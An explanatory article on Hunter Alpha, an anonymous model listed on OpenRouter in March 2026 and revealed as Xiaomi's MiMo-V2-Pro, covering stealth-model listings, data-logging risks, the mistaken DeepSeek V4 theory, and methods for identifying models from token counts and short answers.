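# Hunter Alpha and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro (March 2026)

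## From anonymous listing to launch, 11 to 19 March 2026

A large language model code-named Hunter Alpha appeared on the developer platform OpenRouter on 11 March 2026. It was free to use, and its page did not name a developer. For a week, many people thought it was an early version of V4, the next major model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. On 18 March, Xiaomi, a Chinese company best known for phones and electric cars, said Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its own model, MiMo-V2-Pro. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Pro that day along with two other models, MiMo-V2-Omni and MiMo-V2-TTS, though some accounts date the release to 19 March.

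### The terms in the listing

OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through a single API (application programming interface), the channel through which one piece of software sends requests to another. For example, a shop that wants an AI model to draft replies to customer complaints can have its own software send each complaint to the model through the API and get a draft back. Ordinarily, the shop would need a separate account and somewhat different code for each AI company it wanted to try. On OpenRouter, it changes only the line that names the model, so trying a model of unknown origin takes very little effort. A developer who had been testing "openrouter/hunter-alpha" could later switch to the finished product by changing the name to "xiaomi/mimo-v2-pro".

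The two-sentence description on the model's OpenRouter page, *Hunter Alpha* (2026), advertised a trillion parameters and a context of a million tokens, and presented the model as "built for agentic use" with frameworks such as OpenClaw. Most of the later argument about the model was about these claims.

A parameter is an adjustable number inside a model. The equation of a straight line, *y = ax + b*, has two parameters. Changing *a* tilts the line, and changing *b* moves it up or down. Training a language model means adjusting its parameters a little at a time until it gets better at its task. Hunter Alpha had about a trillion parameters. Models with more parameters generally need more computing power to run, although a designer can reduce the amount needed by having the model use only some of its parameters at each step.

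Tokens are the pieces a model divides text into, often parts of words. "Unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able", while a common word such as "the" is usually a single token. The division varies by model. AI companies bill by the token, and OpenRouter counts usage in tokens.

The context window is the largest amount of text, in tokens, that a model accepts in one request, including the instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. Hunter Alpha's window was 1,048,576 tokens. At the usual rough rate of three English words to four tokens, that is nearly 800,000 words, longer than *War and Peace*. A lawyer asking about a contract longer than the window has to cut the contract or feed it in piece by piece.

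An agent is a system in which a model plans steps, calls tools and acts on the results with little supervision. An ordinary chatbot asked which phone to buy gives a few paragraphs of advice. In a demonstration of MiMo-V2-Omni, Xiaomi's staff asked the system to buy the phone as well. Their single instruction, on behalf of an imaginary student who likes travel photography, was to look for advice on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, choose among three Xiaomi phones, then order one from the retailer JD.com and try to get the price down. Xiaomi says the agent went through more than a dozen posts, compared sellers, haggled with customer service by chat and completed the checkout. An agent's findings generally go back into the context window to inform its next decision, so a long job can fill a small window quickly.

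In that demonstration, the model operated the browser through OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, meaning free software that connects a model to tools such as a web browser, the files on a computer and a command line. The model receives the current state of the screen and picks an action, such as clicking on a seller's name. OpenClaw carries out the action and returns the new state of the screen, and the cycle repeats. People mostly give OpenClaw instructions through messaging apps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 as Warelay, and it went through several more names before becoming OpenClaw at the end of January 2026.

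OpenClaw can run on different companies' models, so users can switch models and keep everything else. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4 is revealed*, that by March OpenClaw was spreading quickly in China among "users of all stripes". An agent also uses far more tokens than a person typing questions. A free model with a very large context window, advertised as suitable for OpenClaw, therefore already had many potential users.

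### Xiaomi, its MiMo team and DeepSeek

Xiaomi, based in Beijing, is the world's third-largest smartphone maker, according to VentureBeat's *Xiaomi stuns with new MiMo-V2-Pro LLM nearing GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 performance*. It moved into electric cars in the early 2020s and sells the SU7 and the YU7, an SUV. MiMo is the name of both its AI model team and the team's models.

The first of these, MiMo-7B, came out in April 2025. It was a small model of about seven billion parameters, trained with a particular emphasis on mathematics and programming. MiMo-V2-Flash matters more for this story. Xiaomi's own release log, *Model Release* (2026), dates it to 16 December 2025. It was far larger, and the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, in *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026), gives its size as 309 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active (used for any one token). Xiaomi published the parameters under the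 MIT licence, which allows anyone to download, alter and resell the model.

Xiaomi opened its own API platform on the same December day. It was a young business when Hunter Alpha appeared: Xiaomi (2026) dates the start of billing to 26 January, only about six weeks before the anonymous listing. In the meantime the team updated MiMo-V2-Flash twice, and a good part of the work went into making it usable in agents. In Xiaomi's own tests the share of tool calls that succeeded rose from 44 per cent in the original version to 64 per cent in January and 97 per cent in February. (A tool call is a request from the model to other software, such as a search or a file operation. An agent that fails at half of them is not much use.)

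Xiaomi was already working on agents in public before March, but little in its catalogue suggested a model like Hunter Alpha. MiMo-V2-Flash had less than a third of Hunter Alpha's advertised parameters, and Xiaomi had trained it for contexts of up to 256,000 tokens, a quarter of Hunter Alpha's window.

Luo Fuli, the head of the MiMo team, had come from DeepSeek. She studied at Peking University and worked at Alibaba's DAMO Academy research institute. At DeepSeek she contributed to DeepSeek-V2, and she joined Xiaomi in November 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Xiaomi Unveils Trio of Large AI Models in $8.7 Billion Bet* (2026). She has also spoken of helping to build R1, DeepSeek's best-known model. If the November date is right, she arrived only weeks before MiMo-V2-Flash came out, and much of the work on that model was probably done before she joined. By January, Peking University was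 presenting her as the leader of MiMo in *How Luo Fuli Keeps an Earthy Touch* (2026). Her career connects DeepSeek to the makers of Hunter Alpha, but nothing in these accounts suggests that DeepSeek helped develop the model.

DeepSeek is an unusual AI company because its parent is a quantitative hedge fund, which trades using mathematical models. Its low-cost models V3 and R1 set off a worldwide fall in technology shares in 2025, as investors began to doubt that American companies needed to spend billions of dollars on computing power for AI. People then watched closely for a successor. In March 2026 DeepSeek had not yet released V4, and Chinese media reported that it might come as early as April. V4 was therefore a natural guess when Hunter Alpha, a powerful, free and apparently Chinese model, appeared a few weeks before then.

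### The week of the listing

Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on Wednesday 11 March. OpenRouter later described it as a "stealth model", its term for a model offered to the public under a code name without naming the developer. A notice on the page warned users that the provider logged all prompts and responses and might use them to improve the model. A second anonymous model, Healer Alpha, which also accepted images and audio, was on the platform in the same period. Caixin Global identifies it as the test version of MiMo-V2-Omni.

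Developers took up Hunter Alpha quickly, and it reached the top of OpenRouter's daily usage chart. Meanwhile, the theory that DeepSeek had built it spread, largely because the advertised size and context window matched what people expected of DeepSeek's V4. Reuters journalists asked the chatbot who had developed it, but it did not name a developer. Neither DeepSeek nor OpenRouter answered their requests for comment. Reuters' first article on the mystery, which survives in LexisNexis' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, did not identify the developer. It set out the case for DeepSeek and also quoted a tester who thought the theory was probably wrong.

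That article went out of date the same day, 18 March, when Xiaomi's MiMo team announced that Hunter Alpha was an "early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro". Reuters ran a second story that day under Baptista's name. OpenRouter's page for Hunter Alpha now has a note to the same effect as the announcement, with a link to the official version.

Xiaomi wrote on its launch page that it had kept working on the model during the week Hunter Alpha was being tested, and that the released version, MiMo-V2-Pro, was significantly better with long contexts and more stable in agents. Xiaomi is the only source for the size of that improvement. Hunter Alpha and MiMo-V2-Pro are therefore not quite the same model, and a developer's experience with one is imperfect evidence about the other.

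The Decoder's *Xiaomi launches three MiMo AI models to power agents, robots, and voice* describes a different role for each model. MiMo-V2-Pro, the flagship, does the planning and decision-making in agents. MiMo-V2-Omni takes in text, images, video and audio, and can also act as an agent. MiMo-V2-TTS turns text into speech. Xiaomi opened the API for MiMo-V2-Pro to the public at the launch, but the model was not available for download, unlike MiMo-V2-Flash. Artificial Analysis noted on 20 March that Xiaomi had not released the model's parameters.

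### Why the sources give two dates

Xiaomi's log lists 18 March as the release date for all three models. OpenRouter's page for the finished MiMo-V2-Pro, *Xiaomi* (2026), has the same date. The Chinese publication Caixin Global reported that Xiaomi unveiled the models on Thursday, 19 March.

A difference in time zones does not explain the conflicting dates well. Clocks in Europe and America run behind those in China, so a Thursday event in China could fall on Wednesday in America, but an event on Wednesday evening in Beijing would still fall on Wednesday in London or New York. OpenRouter and the American press are not the only sources for the 18th. Xiaomi, a Beijing company, has the same date in its log, and Baptista's story, datelined "Beijing, March 18", says that the MiMo team made its statement on Wednesday.

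None of these sources gives the hour of the announcement, but the time stamps on the news reports narrow it down. The LexisNexis copy of the first Reuters article, in which the developer is still unknown, is stamped 2:03 pm Indian time on 18 March, or 4:33 pm in Beijing. Baptista's dateline means the news was out before midnight. *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'* (2026), an update of the Reuters story published by RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, is stamped 12:45 pm on 19 March and adds a post that Luo Fuli had made on X "on Thursday".

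| Fixed point | Beijing and Hong Kong | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters' first article in the LexisNexis copy, developer unknown | Wed 18 March, 4:33 pm | Wed 18 March, 4:33 am | Wed 18 March, 1:33 am |
| Latest time for Xiaomi's statement, going by Baptista | Wed 18 March, midnight | Wed 18 March, noon | Wed 18 March, 9:00 am |
| RTHK story quoting Luo's post | Thu 19 March, 12:45 pm | Thu 19 March, 12:45 am | Wed 18 March, 9:45 pm |

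The statement therefore probably came in the late afternoon or evening of 18 March, Beijing time. The earlier limit is less certain, because a news site can post an agency's article hours after the agency sends it out, by which time it may be out of date. If the timing is roughly right, Caixin Global may have dated the launch to the 19th because that was the day it became widely known. An announcement late on Wednesday becomes Thursday's news in China, and Luo's own post, which drew a good deal of the attention, appeared on Thursday in China, when it was still Wednesday in California.

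Xiaomi also says on its launch page that Hunter Alpha was listed "one week ago", and a week after 11 March is the 18th. People use that phrase loosely, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the company's log, the OpenRouter page and the Beijing dateline. The 18th is the better date for both the statement and the release.

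## What a stealth model on OpenRouter is

A stealth model is a model that a developer offers under a code name, usually free and for a limited time. OpenRouter knows who the developer is, but users do not. OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) defines the term in much the same way, and adds that the developer may collect what users send in order to train the model. This agreement is newer than Hunter Alpha. The *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates the agreement's first mention in OpenRouter's terms of service to July 2026.

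An open beta also lets the public try an unfinished product, but under the developer's name. A leaked model reaches the public without the developer's permission, such as when someone copies the parameters and posts them online. Users can mistake a stealth model for a leak. *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that many users thought Pony Alpha, a stealth model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was a leaked update from another lab.

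Developers also enter anonymous models in voting arenas. A visitor to an arena such as LMArena types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In April 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba entered a video model under the name HappyHorse in an arena run by Artificial Analysis. The model reached first place, and Alibaba said a few days later that the model was its own, according to *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication GeekPark (极客公园). Arena visitors usually see one or two answers from models the site picks, while OpenRouter users choose the stealth model themselves and can run it for hours on their own files, so the developer sees how it performs on long jobs.

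### How the arrangement works

The developer gives OpenRouter access to a model that runs on servers outside OpenRouter, and OpenRouter then has to hide where the answers come from. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025), a post by a maker of AI coding tools, quotes OpenRouter's staff on how they did this in about 24 hours for an unreleased OpenAI model. API responses can reveal the developer because OpenAI's carry an identifier that begins with "chatcmpl-" and each company has its own format for error messages. The staff changed the identifiers and disguised the errors. This was enough for casual observers, but some experts still recognised the developer from details such as how the model divided text into tokens.

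Token counts are hard to disguise because users see them for every request. In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, Xi (2026) investigated Ox Alpha, a stealth model that appeared in August 2026, by sending the same texts to it and to several known models and comparing the token counts. Services often add hidden instructions to each prompt, so two services that divide text into tokens in the same way can report different totals, but the difference should be the same for every text. If the hidden instructions take up 100 tokens on one service and 25 on the other, the first will report 75 more tokens for every prompt.

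Ox Alpha's token counts were exactly 75 higher than those of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, both on short questions and on long texts in English and Chinese. Three days after these measurements, Zhipu confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. The long texts mattered because three unrelated models also seemed to match on short questions alone.

Once the listing is live, OpenRouter forwards each user's requests to the unnamed provider (the company running the model) and returns the answers. The developer can study the logs and may also get comments from users. For its first public stealth model, Quasar Alpha, OpenRouter asked users to leave feedback in a thread on the chat service Discord.

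The developer or OpenRouter normally reveals the model's real name when the test ends. OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) announced that two free models had been tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and that both had closed immediately. OpenRouter did not redirect requests to the paid model because it wanted to prevent accidental charges. It listed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro separately, with a price.

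### The logging notice and private code

Hunter Alpha's OpenRouter page did not disclose where the servers were or how long the provider would keep users' data. A copy of the page from 13 March, before Xiaomi came forward, already included a notice that the provider logged all prompts and completions and might use them to improve the model.

A prompt is everything the user's software sends, and a completion is everything the model returns. In a simple chat, the prompt is mostly what the person typed. A coding agent sends much more, and Xiaomi reports that the applications that called Hunter Alpha most were all coding tools. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why refunds are failing. The agent opens a dozen files, one of which contains the password to the customer database. The agent may well send that password to the provider with everything else, although the programmer never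 typed it.

Although the programmer can change the password, the code can't be taken back. Until the provider reveals itself, the programmer can't read its privacy policy, check whether the shop has a contract with it, or ask it to delete the data. By the time of the reveal, the provider may have had the code for days. A firm that has promised its clients confidentiality could break that promise with a single request. Training adds another risk, since language models sometimes memorise unusual strings and repeat them to other people. Reuters reported no such incident with Hunter Alpha.

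Some stealth listings have had stronger warnings. When the chipmaker NVIDIA tested a small model as Andromeda Alpha, its OpenRouter listing had a notice against uploading personal or confidential information or using the model for business-critical systems. Hunter Alpha's page had no such warning, even though it recommended the model for agents, which tend to read a lot of files.

OpenRouter says in its current documentation that it does not store prompts or responses unless the user opts in, with a few exceptions such as suspected child abuse material. It does keep metadata, such as the number of tokens in each request. This policy does not limit what the provider keeps. According to ConductAtlas, OpenRouter disclaimed responsibility in its spring 2026 privacy policy for what AI companies did with users' inputs, including training on them.

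Users could tell OpenRouter not to send their requests to providers that train on them, with a separate setting for free models. A copy of the OpenRouter documentation from 25 March 2026 already contains this rule, so it probably applied during Hunter Alpha's test too. If OpenRouter classed the anonymous provider as one that trains on requests, anyone who had opted out for free models should have been unable to use Hunter Alpha.

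Under the September 2026 version of the later agreement, users get free access in return for granting OpenRouter a permanent licence to their content. If a stealth model's listing says so, OpenRouter may pass the content to the developer, but only to train, evaluate and improve that model. OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a scrambled code, but this does not remove names or passwords inside files. OpenRouter says it forbids developers to use the content to work out who someone is. The agreement also bars users from submitting health or financial information. OpenRouter advises people who do not want a developer to train on their content not to use stealth models.

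The terms still vary between listings. Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that Ox Alpha's provider kept every prompt. OpenRouter's *Stealth* page lists Crouton Alpha with a date of 3 November 2026, and the model's notice allows the provider to retain prompts but not to train on them.

Even a provider that keeps to its terms can be hacked. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenRouter dropped three providers after the security company Dragos uncovered months of prompt theft. A stealth provider that logs everything would be an attractive target for similar theft, and its users would not know which company's security they were relying on.

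### Earlier stealth models

On 3 April 2025, OpenRouter let all its users try an unreleased model for the first time. OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025) introduced it as Quasar Alpha, a coding model with a million-token context window, from "one of the model labs". Eleven days later, OpenRouter identified Quasar Alpha and a second test model, Optimus Alpha, as GPT-4.1.

Other developers did the same. Polaris Alpha was an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Sherlock Think Alpha was Grok 4.1 Fast from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Bert-Nebulon Alpha was Mistral Large 3 from the French company Mistral. Xi counted 20 stealth releases by nine developers in 2025 and 2026, on OpenRouter and two other channels. One of the 20 was still anonymous after more than eight months.

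Pony Alpha is the closest precedent for Hunter Alpha. It appeared on 6 February 2026, free and with a 200,000-token context window, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Five days later, Zhipu confirmed that the model was part of its GLM-5 system, according to Reuters' first article about Hunter Alpha. So when Hunter Alpha appeared a month later, developers had just seen a Chinese company test a major model this way. Xiaomi's other test model went up on the same day as Hunter Alpha, according to OpenRouter's *Healer Alpha* (2026).

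| Code name | Listed | Identified | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha | 3 April 2025 | 14 April 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
| Pony Alpha | 6 February 2026 | 11 February 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5 |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August 2026 | 26 August 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash |

### Is the feedback unbiased?

Zeng and colleagues wrote that removing Zhipu's name from Pony Alpha had made the feedback "pure and unbiased" and helped the model get past geopolitical prejudice. This is plausible, since a developer who expects Chinese models to be second-rate, or who has never heard of Zhipu, might not have tried GLM-5 under its own name.

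But their figures on what users guessed count against the stronger claim. About 25 per cent thought Pony Alpha was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 20 per cent thought it was from DeepSeek, 10 per cent thought it was Grok, and the remaining 45 per cent guessed GLM-5. They call these figures preliminary and do not explain how they collected them. If the figures are roughly right, nearly half of those who guessed had the correct brand in mind, and the others were mostly thinking of a more famous one. Pony Alpha had also identified itself as GLM in reply to some prompts. Hunter Alpha's users had a brand in mind too, and many may have been more patient with its mistakes because they thought it was an early version of DeepSeek V4.

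The price is another source of bias, because someone who gets one model for free and pays for another is unlikely to judge them on quality alone. Nabil Haouam, an engineer who builds agents, told Reuters that Hunter Alpha stood out for its combination of a million-token context, reasoning ability and free access. He said comparable models cost real money at scale. Xiaomi says testers consistently found the early version better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a paid model from Anthropic, in most scenarios, but it does not say how many testers there were or how they compared the two models.

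The testers were also a self-selected group of people who follow new listings on a developer platform and did not mind an anonymous provider logging their work. Programmers at banks would mostly have had to avoid the model, so hobby projects and open-source code were probably over-represented. Anonymity also attracts users. GeekPark argued that on the right platform it becomes a form of marketing, because developers may click on a free model with a strange code name when they would ignore one from a company they barely know.

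A fairer test would give the same people the same tasks on several models, with the names hidden and the prices equal. Voting arenas come fairly close for short questions, but not for an agent's work over several hours. The bias matters much less for finding faults. If the model sends a badly formed command to a tool, the developer can see the mistake in the logs and fix it, regardless of who the user was or what they paid.

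### Why the test build is not the released model

A build is a version of software at a particular moment. Hunter Alpha was an early build, and Xiaomi says it improved the model during the week of the test. More training changes a model's behaviour by changing its parameters. A developer can also change the behaviour without changing the parameters, for example by rewriting the model's hidden instructions or letting it reason for longer before it answers.

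Earlier stealth models differed from the finished products. Polaris Alpha was GPT-5.1 with its reasoning effort set to the minimum, so people who tried it did not see what it could do with more time to think. It also had a context window of about 262,000 tokens, while Xi gives 400,000 for the released GPT-5.1. Ox Alpha's window grew from 1,048,576 tokens to 1,310,720.

Hunter Alpha and MiMo-V2-Pro have the same advertised context window, and Xi counts them as an exact match. But this compares only their published specifications, and two builds with identical specifications can behave differently.

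Xiaomi does not say whether it updated Hunter Alpha on OpenRouter during the week or saved the improvements for the release. If it did update the listing, programmers who tried the model on 12 March and 17 March were using different builds under the same name. Either way, a tester who saw Hunter Alpha lose track of a long document cannot assume that MiMo-V2-Pro does the same. Good results may not carry over either, because a change that improves a model at one task can make it worse at another. Xiaomi itself cautioned that the testers' favourable comparison with Claude was "not the final performance".

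## The case that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek V4

Hunter Alpha's advertised size and context window matched the rumours about DeepSeek V4. The chatbot described itself as Chinese and gave the same knowledge cutoff as DeepSeek's own chatbot. At least one engineer thought it reasoned like a DeepSeek model, and Chinese media expected V4 within weeks. These observations were mostly sound, but Hunter Alpha was not DeepSeek V4.

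Even an accurate clue supports DeepSeek as the developer only if a DeepSeek model was more likely to produce it than another company's model. The obvious alternatives were other Chinese AI companies, such as Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi, so the useful comparison is with how often their models would have produced the same clues.

### Size, context window and timing

Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer who analysed Hunter Alpha, told Reuters that its scale and context window matched specifications that had circulated for V4 since early 2026: about a trillion parameters and a million tokens. His comments appear in a copy of Reuters' first article on the website of DZRH News, a Philippine broadcaster.

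Neither a trillion parameters nor a context window of a million tokens was unusual by March 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had reached a trillion parameters in July 2025. The older stealth models listed on OpenRouter's page for Hunter Alpha include two early versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, with windows of 1.8 million tokens, and two models called Sonoma, with 2 million. Fewer models had both features, so the match was some evidence that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek V4. But figures in rumours and advertisements are often rounded, so a model with 900 billion parameters and one with 1.1 trillion could both have seemed to fit.

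The match was also based on rumours about V4. If those were wrong, it was not evidence that Hunter Alpha resembled V4.

The forecasts of an April launch made DeepSeek a reasonable suspect, because companies often run stealth tests shortly before a launch. But people had been expecting V4 for a while, so the same reasoning applied to almost any strong anonymous model that appeared in early 2026. It had already failed once in February, when Pony Alpha appeared and people asked whether it was DeepSeek V4, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. That model turned out to be Zhipu's.

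DeepSeek also had no known record of testing models this way. OpenRouter's page lists only a few developers of earlier stealth models, and DeepSeek is not among them. DeepSeek could have started at any time, but the record gave no particular reason to expect one of its models.

### The chatbot's account of itself

In Reuters' tests, Hunter Alpha described itself as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" and gave May 2025 as its knowledge cutoff, the point after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. DeepSeek's chatbot gave the same month. When asked who had made it, Hunter Alpha replied, "I only know my name, my parameter scale and my context window length."

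A language model cannot look up the records of its own training. It answers a question about its origin as it does any other, by generating a plausible continuation of the text it has received. The answer may come from instructions the developer placed ahead of the user's message, from examples the developer wrote for training, or from web pages where people have posted conversations with other chatbots. Training on those pages is one way a model can come to name the wrong company.

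Hunter Alpha very probably had hidden instructions. NC Bench (2026), a site that tests how well models follow writing instructions, published the usage record of a request it sent on 11 March for the opening of a murder mystery with exactly 20 words in every sentence. The request was 46 tokens long by OpenRouter's standard count, but the provider counted 2,083. Different ways of dividing text into tokens could not produce such a gap in a few lines of English. The provider had also taken 2,048 of the tokens from a cache, so it had recently processed a request with the same beginning. Most likely, the provider put about 2,000 tokens of its own text, or roughly 1,500 words, in front of the request.

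Such additions are common. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) reports that the same one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens on xAI's Grok 4.7 and 12 on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nobody outside Xiaomi has published Hunter Alpha's hidden text, but a developer might typically include a model's name, parameter count and context length, and all three were on the public listing. If the chatbot was repeating its instructions, its answers to the journalists came from a company that was trying to stay anonymous.

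The refusal to name a developer was not evidence for any particular company, since any company running a stealth test would want its name withheld. The description "Chinese" made an American developer less likely, but did not distinguish DeepSeek from its Chinese rivals.

The cutoff was slightly more useful, but any developer's model released in March 2026 could easily have had data ending in May 2025, because collecting data and training a large model take months. The cutoff also matched that of a chatbot DeepSeek already had in service, and Jungco (2026), in *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz*, describes the date as one shared with DeepSeek's previous releases. That match is odd because V4 was supposed to be a new generation, and DeepSeek might well have given it newer data.

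Self-descriptions are better evidence when they contradict what the developer or seller wants people to think. Pony Alpha sometimes identified itself as GLM, which was correct. Parikh found a service that sold access to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but the model identified itself as Google's Gemma 4, and the token counts matched that model. Hunter Alpha gave no self-description of this kind in the tests that Reuters described.

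### The reasoning style

Dewhurst thought the "chain-of-thought pattern" was probably the strongest signal. A chain of thought is the working a reasoning model writes out before its final answer. One model may restate the question and then check each step, while another may try an answer and then go back to revise it. Dewhurst argued that this style is hard to disguise and tends to reflect how a developer trained the model.

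Research supports the general idea that a model can be identified from its responses. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues, whose software attributed chat responses to the right one of five models 97 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But that software had learned from labelled text by all five models. Dewhurst had no text from V4, because DeepSeek had not released it, and could compare Hunter Alpha only with older DeepSeek models. Reuters does not report how many answers he read, or whether he compared them with the reasoning of other Chinese models without knowing which was which.

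A rival could also have picked up DeepSeek's style by training on text that DeepSeek's models had written, a technique called distillation. After DeepSeek published the parameters of R1, its reasoning model, in January 2025, any company could run R1 on a large set of problems and train its own model to imitate the reasoning. None of the reports on Hunter Alpha offers evidence that Xiaomi did this, but the possibility makes the style weaker evidence that DeepSeek built the model.

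### Ozkul's objection

Umur Ozkul, who runs independent AI benchmark tests, told Reuters that Hunter Alpha was probably not DeepSeek V4. He had found that its architectural patterns and what Reuters called its "token-related behaviour" differed from those of DeepSeek's existing systems. He said the speculation was understandable given the timing and the advertised capabilities.

"Token-related behaviour" probably means that Hunter Alpha divided text differently from DeepSeek's models. A program called a tokenizer divides text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model learns language in terms of those pieces. Changing the vocabulary late in development would mean repeating much of the model's training, so developers tend to keep the same tokenizer for several generations.

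A month before Hunter Alpha appeared, the blogger davedean (2026) used token counts to identify Pony Alpha's tokenizer in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, much as Xi later did with Ox Alpha. If a service reports 2,014 tokens for the prompt "hello" and 2,018 for "hello elephant", then "elephant" takes four tokens, however much hidden text the service adds to both prompts. A tester can compare these differences with the counts from published tokenizers, which run on a laptop.

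davedean did this for 17 strings. Some of the results for Pony Alpha were:

| Test string | Pony Alpha | Zhipu's GLM-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "indivisibility" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A 15-digit number | 9 | 9 | 5 | 15 |
| DeepSeek's start-of-text marker | 11 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Three animal emoji | 7 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Strings that matched Pony Alpha, out of 17 | | 16 | 10 | 11 |

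Ordinary words do little to distinguish tokenizers, because many tokenizers split them into the same number of pieces. Numbers are more useful, and the counts for the 15-digit number suggest that DeepSeek's tokenizer groups digits in threes while Qwen's takes them one at a time. The markers that a developer uses to structure its training text are more useful still. DeepSeek's tokenizer treats its own start-of-text marker as a single token, while the others break it into 11 pieces.

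DeepSeek's tokenizer matched on 10 of the 17 strings even though DeepSeek had nothing to do with Pony Alpha, so a partial match is weak evidence. A full match is much stronger evidence, but it identifies only a family of models, and another company can adopt a published tokenizer. davedean concluded that Pony Alpha was probably the coming GLM-5 three days before Zhipu confirmed it. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* notes that researchers had likewise fingerprinted Ox Alpha before Zhipu came forward.

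Ozkul's argument had two weaknesses in March. Reuters did not publish his test strings or counts, so readers could not check them. He also compared Hunter Alpha with DeepSeek's older models, but DeepSeek might have changed its tokenizer for V4. His point about architecture is harder to assess because someone using a model through an API cannot see its layers. They have to infer them from indirect signs, such as how much responses slow down as prompts get longer, and those signs also depend on the provider's computers.

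### Identifying a model from one-word answers

Two studies published after the episode measured how well very short answers can identify a model. Both rely on language models being bad at choosing at random.

Bruckner asked 165 models on OpenRouter for things such as a random number, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. He used ten tasks in each of four languages, and most models answered each of the 40 combinations 30 times. Asked in English for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The distribution of a model's answers across all 40 combinations is its fingerprint. Collecting the roughly 326,000 responses cost $34.44.

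Bruckner then tested whether the fingerprints could confirm a claimed identity. Making such a test stricter means it accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine models. At the setting where the two errors were equally common, each occurred 7.3 per cent of the time. With only eight of the 40 combinations, both rates were 10.6 per cent.

Finding the family of an unknown model was harder. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of the model with the most similar fingerprint. This was right 59.5 per cent of the time, against 18.4 per cent by chance. The method correctly labelled six of the eight DeepSeek models, but only 46 per cent of its DeepSeek labels were correct, which implies about seven false positives. Some of these may reflect a real connection to DeepSeek. The American company Deep Cogito, for example, built one of its models on DeepSeek-V3, and that model's fingerprint was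 closest to those of three DeepSeek models.

Parikh got much higher accuracy on a different problem, identifying an unlabelled model from 94 candidates. He asked each candidate 96 questions such as "Name a smell" and recorded how often it gave each answer. He then calculated how likely each candidate was to give the unlabelled model's answers and picked the most likely one. Forty answers were enough to identify the exact model 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.1 per cent by chance.

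The method would not have been this accurate on Hunter Alpha, because it can only choose among models it has sampled, and in March 2026 no outsider had a labelled sample of either DeepSeek V4 or MiMo-V2-Pro. Bruckner's family test is closer to the problem of identifying Hunter Alpha, since it has to assign a model to a family using only samples from related models. It was wrong about four times in ten.

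Hidden instructions make the task harder. In Parikh's tests, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and a one-sentence persona with a made-up name lowered it by 9 to 16. Hunter Alpha had a made-up name and apparently about 2,000 tokens of instructions.

Bruckner's census includes MiMo-V2-Pro's successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, whose fingerprint fell among those of Alibaba's Qwen models. If Hunter Alpha's answers were similar, this method would have counted against DeepSeek but wrongly pointed to Alibaba. The result also isn't good evidence that Xiaomi built on Qwen. NVIDIA made one of the models in the census from Llama 3.3, and its fingerprint was closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's. Bruckner attributes this to heavy further training, which can overwrite the traces of a model's origin.

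### Combining the clues

A short odds calculation shows how weak clues can add up to a confident guess, and how one strong clue can overturn it. All the percentages in the table are illustrative, not measured.

If the timing and general character of Hunter Alpha made DeepSeek as likely as all the other Chinese developers combined, the odds start at 1 to 1, a probability of 50 per cent. Each clue then multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing it if DeepSeek was the developer, divided by the chance of seeing it if DeepSeek was not.

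| Clue | Chance if DeepSeek | Chance if another Chinese developer | Effect on the odds | Probability of DeepSeek afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Size and context match the rumours | 50% | 25% | 2 to 1 for | 67% |
| May 2025 cutoff | 30% | 25% | 1.2 to 1 for | 71% |
| Familiar reasoning style | 60% | 30% | 2 to 1 for | 83% |
| Tokenizer differs from DeepSeek's | 4.75% | 95% | 20 to 1 against | 19% |

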